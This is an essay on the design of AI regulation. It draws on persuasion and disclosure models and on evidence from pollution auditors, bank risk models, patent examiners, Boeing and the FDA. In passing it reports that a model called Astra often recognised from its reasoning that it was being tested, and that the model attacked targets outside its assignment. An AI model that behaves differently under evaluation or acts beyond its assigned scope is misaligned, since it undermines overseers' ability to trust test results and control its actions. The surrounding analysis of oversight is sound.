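The regulator gains nothing from this test. It makes the right decision on 70 systems (30 safe ones approved and 40 unsafe ones rejected), the same number as if it had rejected all 100 without testing them. Yet every reported result is true, and the regulator understands how the test works and why the developers chose it. It still approves the systems that pass because approving them is as likely to be right as rejecting them. The test can even look rigorous, since all 40 systems it fails are unsafe.

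A regulator that can't design the test itself can still limit the damage by requiring a higher standard of proof. If it required 90% confidence, the developers could get at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of systems approved, and only about 3 unsafe systems would get through. The developers also need to know what the regulator believes. If it thinks that only 20% of systems are safe, it would expect the test above to pass 20 safe systems and about 34 unsafe ones. A pass would then give it only 37% confidence, and it would approve none. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem for a prosecutor who does not know the judge's starting belief. Since nobody knows what share of new AI systems is safe, developers who want to be sure of approval may have to design more informative tests than the simple example suggests.

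Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the informed party commits to a test in advance and cannot distort the result. They see drug trials as an especially clear case, because companies must submit the design to the American regulator beforehand and leading medical journals consider only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara also use a pharmaceutical company's choice of early experiments as an example of influence through testing. An AI developer that can revise a test after seeing the scores has more freedom than a drug company.

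Being free to hide results does not necessarily win developers more approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives the informed party a larger gain, so 60% is the limit in this example either way. But that limit holds only if the regulator takes into account how the evidence was produced. A regulator that took every pass as proof of safety would approve all 100 systems if the developers wrote a test that no system could fail. For AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that the regulator understands the test.

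Such design choices can also favour caution. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, counting refusals as correct on the laboratory questions made a worrying result more likely, whereas a higher warning level on the coronavirus test would let more systems stay below it.

### A second informant who disagrees

A regulator that can neither check claims nor design tests can still ask another informant. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two informed experts in turn, where the second expert hears the first's advice before giving their own. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

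Return to the developer that wants a rule 0.1 laxer than needed, and add a challenger who also knows the true need but wants a rule 0.1 stricter. The developer speaks first and names a figure. The regulator accepts it unless the challenger proposes a rule at least 0.2 stricter, in which case it adopts the challenger's proposal. (The 0.2 is twice the challenger's bias.)

Suppose the true need is 0.6, so the developer wants 0.5 and the challenger wants 0.7. If the developer truthfully says 0.6, the challenger would have to propose at least 0.8 for the regulator to listen. That is no closer to 0.7 than 0.6 is, so the challenger has no reason to object. If the developer says 0.5 instead, the challenger can propose 0.7 and the regulator will adopt it. That rule is 0.2 from what the developer wanted, compared with 0.1 if it had told the truth. Smaller and larger understatements don't help the developer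 either, because the challenger's objection always leads to a rule stricter than the true need.

The regulator now learns the exact need over most of the scale without verifying anything. The method fails near the top, because an objection to a claim of 0.9 would have to propose 1.1, which is off the scale. For needs above 0.8, the developer can credibly say only "above 0.8", and the regulator sets a rule of 0.9. The remaining variance is 0.2 × (0.2²/12), or about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when the developer is the only source. *A model of expertise* proves that two experts who each speak once can never reveal everything, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may do so.

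The informants' interests have to conflict over the rule itself. Several frontier developers may compete for customers and still all want a laxer rule, so a consultation with all of them can look broad but teach the regulator little more than consulting one. The model leaves out the possibility that each developer holds different evidence. An extreme challenger is less useful than a moderate one. If the challenger wanted rules 0.3 stricter, the regulator would have to require a gap of 0.6 before listening, and no objection could then count against a developer claiming more than 0.4.

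For AI, the most demanding assumption is that the challenger knows as much as the developer. A campaign group without access to the system can object, but it cannot tell a truthful 0.6 from a false 0.5. A challenger with access may depend on the developer for its next contract, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. The developer could buy its silence, just as the firm buys the agency's in Laffont and Tirole's model. Deciding who should act as challenger, and who should pay them, is a problem of institutional design.

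### Why one remedy rarely covers another's gap

In all of these models, a regulator that understands its informant's motives does at least as well by listening as by ignoring the information, although it may do no better when the developer designs the test. The models support changing the terms on which developers supply information rather than refusing it, and the possible changes are not interchangeable.

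Suppose a law lets officials check every published result but leaves testing voluntary. If half the developers have no results, those that score below 0.41 can still withhold their scores and appear untested. Requiring developers to test and publish prevents this, but a developer that designs its own test can still get 60 of 100 systems approved when only 30 are safe. If the regulator designs the test and the developer runs it in private, the regulator again hears only "low" or "high" unless it can verify the score.

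A well-informed challenger can make up for some of this. In the example, it brought out nearly the whole truth without any verification, and it might also object that a test was too easy or that a result was missing. But it could do so only because it knew what the developer knew, which for an AI system usually requires access to the system and its records. A law that invites outsiders to comment without giving them that access adds little information.

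The assumption that matters most for AI is that the regulator knows how the developer produced the evidence. The regulator can interpret a developer's silence about a test only if it knows whether the developer ran it, five good scores only if it knows how many other scores there were, and a pass only if it knows how often an unsafe system would also pass. A regulator with a limited budget may therefore learn more from a complete list of the tests a developer planned and ran, including the abandoned ones, than from a longer account of the results the developer chose to publish.

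## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and political access

The models in the previous section assume that a regulator treats a developer's silence as bad news, and that a well-informed challenger will speak up. Experiments can test both assumptions. The most informative ones come from outside AI, and the best of them is about pollution auditors in India.

### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game at computer terminals for cash. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. Another, the receiver, then had to act on the sender's disclosure or silence. If receivers assumed the worst when senders stayed silent, senders would disclose nearly everything.

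In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The researchers also asked the players what they expected. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and on average senders' expectations were right. This suggests that senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough.

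Feedback matters because each round corrects only part of the error. In the earlier example, where every developer has a safety result between 0 and 1, a regulator that began by treating silent developers as average would halve its estimate of their results each time it learned the true ones, from 0.5 to about 0.03 after four rounds. A perfectly rational regulator would work this out before the first round, but many of the volunteers apparently did not.

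An AI regulator will rarely get such feedback. It has to see a test result to learn that a developer's silence about the test meant the result was bad, and a result from internal deployment may never come out if the developer withholds it. The senders in the game always had something to disclose, but a regulator may not know that a developer ran a test. A professional regulator could be warier than a volunteer, though, because it has more time and experience.

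A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. An AI regulator could do the same for itself with a standard form that has a space for each expected test, since a blank space is harder to overlook than a paragraph missing from a long system card.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

A regulator that is suspicious of what a company reports may want someone else to check it. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have outside audits. The auditor must measure a factory's emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

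The system's rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and a firm could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings. The board trusted the reports so little that its review was mostly a formality, and the industry asked a court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

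Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change these terms at random. Their sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The control group of 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

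- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

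Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the board never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the repeat readings in both groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, with the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of audit readings over repeat readings that met the legal limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
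| Audit readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The gap was most striking for particle readings in the control group, where auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit but only 41% of the repeat measurements did. Accurate readings can cluster just under a limit if plants clean up only as far as the law requires. Duflo and colleagues also considered whether regulatory capture had led to a limit that plants could narrowly meet. Under either explanation, real emissions would cluster there too, but the repeat measurements showed that they did not.

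The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked in both groups at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often when it worked on the new terms. This suggests that the drop didn't happen only because more honest firms volunteered for the new scheme. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

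### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

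The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board seldom imposed serious penalties for smaller violations. It issued a closure warning or disconnected utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported its readings honestly. By the same logic, an honest report on an AI system will change a developer's behaviour only if a bad result has consequences.

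The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the high readings were genuine, because these plants had long records of violations.

About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new terms did not significantly change this. The results suggest that the control plants that didn't file included some especially heavy polluters, which matters because better auditors are of little use if the worst companies can avoid an audit.

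### Which part of the package worked

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered. Duflo and colleagues introduced them together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, and because they expected some not to work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the work will be tempted to skip readings.

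The researchers call their evidence on the separate effects tentative. Auditors' readings at the assigned plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. But the new pay scheme began at the same time for every plant in that group, so something else may have caused the jump. In the control group, auditors reported more accurately after a recent surprise check, which suggests that checking has an effect of its own.

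So the trial supports making several changes together, rather than only assigning AI auditors at random or only moving their fees into a central fund. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

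### Repeating a reading and repeating a judgment

An outside AI evaluator can have the same conflict of interest if it depends on the developer for its next contract. The remedy is harder to apply to AI because it requires a second team that can measure the same thing in the same way.

Some AI tests can be repeated by a second team. UK AISI counted how often Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, and another team could repeat the count using the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same scoring rules. The two counts would differ a little, as emissions do from one week to the next, but a large gap would show that something was wrong.

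In Gujarat, the law had fixed the pollution limit in advance, and the auditor only had to measure against it. Many of the judgments that decide whether an AI system is released can't be checked with a measuring instrument. If one team sets the warning level on OpenAI's coronavirus test at 0.75 and another sets it at 0.40, a third opinion does not reveal which team was dishonest. The same is true of a finding that safeguards are "sufficient". Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could do harm, because each would earn more by guessing what the other will say than by reporting an unusual concern.

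Plants also knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. Unannounced visits were a good defence. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Astra's reasoning often indicated it did. Unannounced tests do not help much if the model can recognise them from their content, so evaluators may also need records of ordinary use.

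Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms, whereas only a few companies train frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them. An evaluator assigned to one developer this year could expect to be assigned to it again soon. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator surely would. But longer assignments also give evaluators and developers more time to become close.

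### More inspections with less discretion

A government can also send its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a second trial, which ran alongside the first and covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the first trial. The researchers assigned half of the 960 plants to receive twice as many inspections and required the board to target the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more often.

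The supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* rules out some simple explanations. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in, and they treated similar findings alike. Plants in the two groups dropped out of the final survey at similar rates. A letter reminding plants of their legal obligations had no significant effect either.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because those inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the board chose itself. When it chose, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it is less reliable than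 a direct comparison between randomly chosen groups.

Inspecting by a fixed rule or at random could stop officials from using their discretion to protect a company, but in Gujarat it would also have discarded useful knowledge about which plants to visit. One plant's file shows how the board could use that knowledge. After an inspection in September 2008, the board ordered the plant to close in January 2009, and the plant installed new equipment within weeks. The board inspected twice more, ordered another closure in May, and relented in June only after the plant had changed its production process.

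Even so, the board's information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator could be in a worse position if it decided where to look by reading developers' own system cards, because developers would then influence the inspections by choosing what went into the cards. Random checks on a small share of tests and internal logs would be a sensible protection, even if the regulator used its own judgment to choose most inspections. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could visit every one, so the difficult choice is which models and records to examine.

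### Donors at congressional offices

Auditors and inspectors matter once a rule exists, but companies also compete for legislators' attention while the rule is being written. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donations help people get meetings. A political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members from those districts, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Since every visitor had donated, any difference between the two groups of offices came from what the offices had been told.

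When offices knew that visitors were political donors, senior policymakers made themselves available between three and four times as often. Meetings with the member of Congress or the chief of staff were rare, however. According to a press report quoted on Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices offered one to visitors they took for ordinary constituents. That is at most four offices, so the exact ratio between donors and constituents at this level depends on a handful of meetings.

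In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman note that the visitors were not wealthy or well-known donors, and that large donors might get access far more easily. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and it also does not show why the offices responded as they did. According to ThinkProgress, the two researchers thought officials might want to please potential donors, but might also expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

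That uncertainty matters for AI because a frontier developer can offer both money and technical knowledge, and an official who meets its staff may want either. If the official wants the knowledge, the meeting could improve the law. It could also leave the official with only one side's account, especially if a critic with equally good information cannot get an appointment. Kalla and Broockman measured who got a meeting, not what legislators did afterwards, so their result supports one step in a possible mechanism of capture. In an experiment closer to the AI case, researchers would tell some offices that the visitors had technical expertise, make no mention of donations, and then track what happened to the bill.

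## Banks and aircraft makers that supplied their own safety figures

Since 2007, some large banks have used their own risk models to calculate part of their safety requirements, and researchers can compare those models' forecasts with later loan defaults. Banking is the closest statistical parallel in any industry to a frontier AI developer whose own tests determine which safeguards it must add.

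### How a bank's forecast sets its capital

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Shareholders often prefer to put in less. The first international capital rules, agreed in 1988 and known as Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad groups with a fixed requirement for each. An ordinary company loan of €100 needed €8 of capital however risky the company was, so banks could pick the riskiest and best-paying loans in a group without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year. A formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

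Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without security and puts the chance of default at 0.38%. The formula requires about €5.2 million of capital. If the true chance is 0.54%, the bank should hold about €6.1 million, so the small error lets it hold €0.9 million too little. A bias like this becomes visible only across thousands of loans. This company will probably repay, and a default wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, because some companies with a true risk of 0.38% also default.

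Supervisors had to approve these models. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years, and after approval it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. It also could not move individual loans in and out of the scheme to suit itself. OpenAI needed no comparable approval for the thresholds it applied to Astra.

### German banks and the loans that counted

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not yet for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the two groups of loans as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had adopted the new approach.

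The main test looks at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimate affected capital at only one of them. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

The default estimates that determined banks' capital requirements were also lower than actual default rates. They averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Estimates that had no effect on capital averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of those loans defaulted, so these forecasts were about right or slightly too high.

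The formula is steepest for borrowers who look very safe, so a small reduction in their estimated risk lowers a bank's required capital the most. Banks also understated risk the most for these borrowers.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the bank's estimates | Capital per €100, using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.9 | €6.1 |
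| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By a rough calculation, basing capital requirements on actual default rates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital against the unsecured part of these loans.

Some evidence suggests that the banks knew their estimates were too low. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year, which points to a motive. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, and Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks understood the risk. They had to work out the interest rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The higher interest also counts against a more innocent explanation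 they consider, that when several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may win the loan and only its estimate enters the register. An over-optimistic bank would be expected to charge less interest.

Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when the loans moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have rewritten them. But in 2009, estimates for loans issued during the first year of the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans issued the year before. Staff may have left bad news out of the qualitative information they feed into a model, such as doubts about a company's managers. That would make the approved model's forecasts worse without any change to the model, and it can happen without anyone committing fraud.

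The approved models were better at telling weak borrowers from strong ones than the models still awaiting approval, so a supervisor who checked only how they ranked borrowers would have found no problem. An AI test could have the same flaw if it ranked AI models correctly by danger but placed all of them too far below the warning level.

It is harder to say whether this was regulatory capture. The new approach was so expensive to adopt that only the largest banks did so, and they then increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. That looks like the system a dominant firm would like best, since it was lenient but expensive to adopt. But supervisors had hundreds of models to check, assessed them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues find the results consistent with either captured or naive supervisors. They also did not weigh the weaker protection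 against the benefits of more lending, so the study does not establish that the public lost overall.

### Trading losses above the forecast

Banks also forecast how much they could lose by trading shares, bonds and currencies. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A higher figure requires the bank to hold more capital, so it has the same reason to understate the risk. But each day's trading results test the forecast. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate forecasts should exceed its figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average, however risky its trading is.

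Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter in the calm years before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when accurate figures mattered most. The average for the whole period, 0.54, looks fine but obscures this increase.

Even an honest forecast can fail in a financial crisis, so the researchers checked which banks had the breaches. A bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after allowing for its usual record and for conditions that affected every bank. A weak bank that understates its risk gets lower capital requirements now and faces a penalty later, perhaps when raising money is easier or when it is under less scrutiny.

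The penalty rules provided another test. Regulators put a bank with up to four breaches in a year in a green zone and one with five to nine in a yellow zone, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank in the yellow zone already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank's model would not suddenly get worse at the fifth breach. But with 16 banks, there can't be many quarters so close to the threshold, and a bank with five breaches may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four.

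Later work supports the general finding. The economist Elizaveta Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger dataset, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found a plausible explanation. Banks can choose how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use, and those with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Each choice can be defensible when a supervisor looks at it alone.

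An AI regulator would have far fewer outcomes to learn from than bank regulators do. Bank regulators can check a trading forecast against the market the next day and a loan forecast within a year, but if safeguards work, there may never be a catastrophe against which to check a threshold for catastrophic harm. A bias as large as the German banks' could last for years without anyone being able to calculate it. The bank studies do not show that AI developers have such a bias. OpenAI chose the more severe label for Astra, which is the opposite of what such a bias would produce, but a handful of decisions is too few to calculate an average bias.

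### Several banks rating the same loan

When there are few outcomes to check estimates against, a regulator can compare several estimates of the same thing. Large American loans often come from a group of banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the reports of 15 banks on loans to more than 7,500 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

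Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The low-capital banks' estimates also did a poorer job of explaining the interest rates they charged, perhaps because the staff who set the rates knew things that the regulator's form left out. A greater appetite for risk would not explain this mismatch, even if it might lead a bank to honestly see less danger. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), came to the same conclusion.

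Comparing banks' risk estimates reveals disagreement and a motive for it, but not which estimate is right. Other research finds less of a pattern. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found wide differences among nine large American banks, but only a few banks' estimates of default risk were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links the differences to the banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

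This method has no direct equivalent in AI because competing developers do not all assess the same model. A regulator could create one by giving several evaluators the same access to one system. It could then compare their estimates and ask why they differ.

### Supervisors who judged the same bank differently

Even with identical information, regulators can reach different decisions. A 1994 law made state and federal supervisors take turns examining most banks licensed by American states, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so a bank doesn't choose which one examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal supervisors on the same banks. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as examinations of state banks with under $10 billion in assets, from 1996 to 2010.

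Federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital.

At least some of the state supervisors' leniency probably delayed necessary repairs, though the federal supervisors could also have been too harsh. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks could not repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. Banks on which federal and state supervisors differed more were also more likely to fail later.

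Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when the supervisors were short of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door", in which officials take jobs at the firms they regulate. So a regulator may be lenient with a firm because it wants to protect jobs, which is also a public interest, or because it lacks the resources to supervise the firm properly. A government that hopes to attract AI companies could be lenient for the first reason, and most new AI agencies will lack resources.

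### Patent examiners and their next employers

The revolving door does seem to matter at a different agency, the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors hire a law firm to handle their application, and these firms like to recruit former examiners, often at much higher pay. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched over a million applications to the examiners who decided them, and matched departing examiners to the firms that later hired them. The "regulated firm" here is therefore the law firm handling the application, and usually not the company that wants the patent.

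Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. On its own, this could mean that people take jobs with firms whose work they already admire, or that these firms submit better applications. Several further results make those explanations less likely:

- Examiners who left were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They may have wanted to work in that area without knowing who would have a vacancy.
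- They favoured firms near the university they had attended, and examiners who stayed at the office did not.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring.
- Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common if imperfect sign of lower quality.

The office assigns applications almost randomly within each specialist unit, so examiners could not easily choose strong applications from firms they liked.

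The result fits Laffont and Tirole's model, in which a later job can reward a favour, but examiners who merely wanted to avoid annoying a possible employer would produce the same figures without any deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against concluding that the government should ban such moves, because a ban could discourage talented people from joining the office and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They cite a finding that law firms defending accused companies tended to hire the American securities regulator's tougher prosecutors.

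One likely reason the revolving door matters at the patent office and not among state bank supervisors is that a junior patent examiner decides thousands of small cases almost alone, and a supervisor mostly just signs off. A bank rating gets more attention. An AI agency with a few large cases and several officials on each would be more like the bank supervisors, but its staff would have far fewer possible private employers, so offending one could matter more.

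### What Boeing did for its own regulator

The studies of banks and patents cover enough decisions to reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but they contain little evidence of who knew what, or when. Official investigators can find that out because they obtain emails and question witnesses. However, they choose cases because something went badly wrong, so their findings don't show how often the same arrangement works.

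Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority staff reported the findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

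US law lets the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegate parts of its work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked much of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. They depended on Boeing for their careers, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on the plants for their next contract. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

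Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep pilot training short. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. According to the committee, Boeing employees discussed in 2013 how calling MCAS a new function might bring more certification and training work. They proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the authorized representatives agreed.

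In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that four authorized representatives knew about the test and that the FAA never heard of it.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the aircraft's tail surface much further. On the same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, believing the software activated only during rare, high-speed manoeuvres. The group that set training requirements later approved a computer course with no simulator session.

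According to Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, two of the company's technical pilots learned about the wider scope of MCAS in November 2016 and did not correct what they had told the training group. Prosecutors held back a fraud charge on certain conditions. Boeing accepted responsibility for the pilots' conduct and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His acquittal is separate from Boeing's admission, but it is a reason to be careful about saying who deceived whom.

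According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, so the training group could have learned this from its own colleagues. The simulator result, however, was in Boeing's files, and the FAA had no way to know that it should ask for it. A duty to hand over all relevant tests, or random checks of the company's records, might have revealed it.

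The FAA also did not always act on what it knew. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to a safety demand.

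The training decision comes closer to information capture than anything in the bank studies. A regulator made a specific decision that favoured a company, the company had withheld important facts, and the public was worse off. It would still fall short of Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, which requires a consistent or repeated pattern. In the FAA's defence, American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the crashes, under much the same system of delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue. The evidence is compatible with both views, because a system that relies on companies' honesty can work for years and then fail when one has an unusually strong reason to withhold information.

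### Drug companies under tighter control

Pharmaceutical companies also run and pay for the trials their products depend on, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls much more of the process. A company must submit its plan before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. The company and the FDA can agree in writing on the design of the large final trials, including what counts as success. The company must enter most trials in a public register. When it applies for approval, it gives the FDA the results for individual patients. FDA statisticians reanalyse these results, and inspectors can visit the clinics to compare the data with patients' records.

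These controls make it hard for a company to change its measure of success after seeing the results, or to hide how many trials it ran. The company also carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence is poor, the drug stays off the market.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) shows how much difference a regulator's access to trial data makes. The FDA had files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and judged 38 of the trials positive. Medical journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Doctors who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the published trials had succeeded, while the FDA knew that the figure for all trials was 51%. The companies had the same motives in dealing with the FDA as with doctors,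 but they couldn't hide a failed trial from the FDA because it had a list of the trials and the data from each.

Public registration has worked less well than the FDA's private access. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that companies, universities and other sponsors had posted results by the legal deadline for only 41% of the trials whose results were due. The FDA had the power to fine sponsors that missed the deadline but had not used it.

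An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the list of planned tests and the access to raw results, but the rest would be harder. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, while a developer may change a model several times in the months a trial would take. Drug trials also count events that happen to patients, such as heart attacks, whereas many AI tests are meant to predict future harm.

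The FDA has faced accusations of capture too. Since 1992 companies have paid it fees in return for decisions by a deadline, and the fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Officials also move into the industry. A 2016 *BMJ* study by Bien and Prasad followed 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the agency and found that 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Unlike the patent study, it did not test whether those reviewers had been more lenient.

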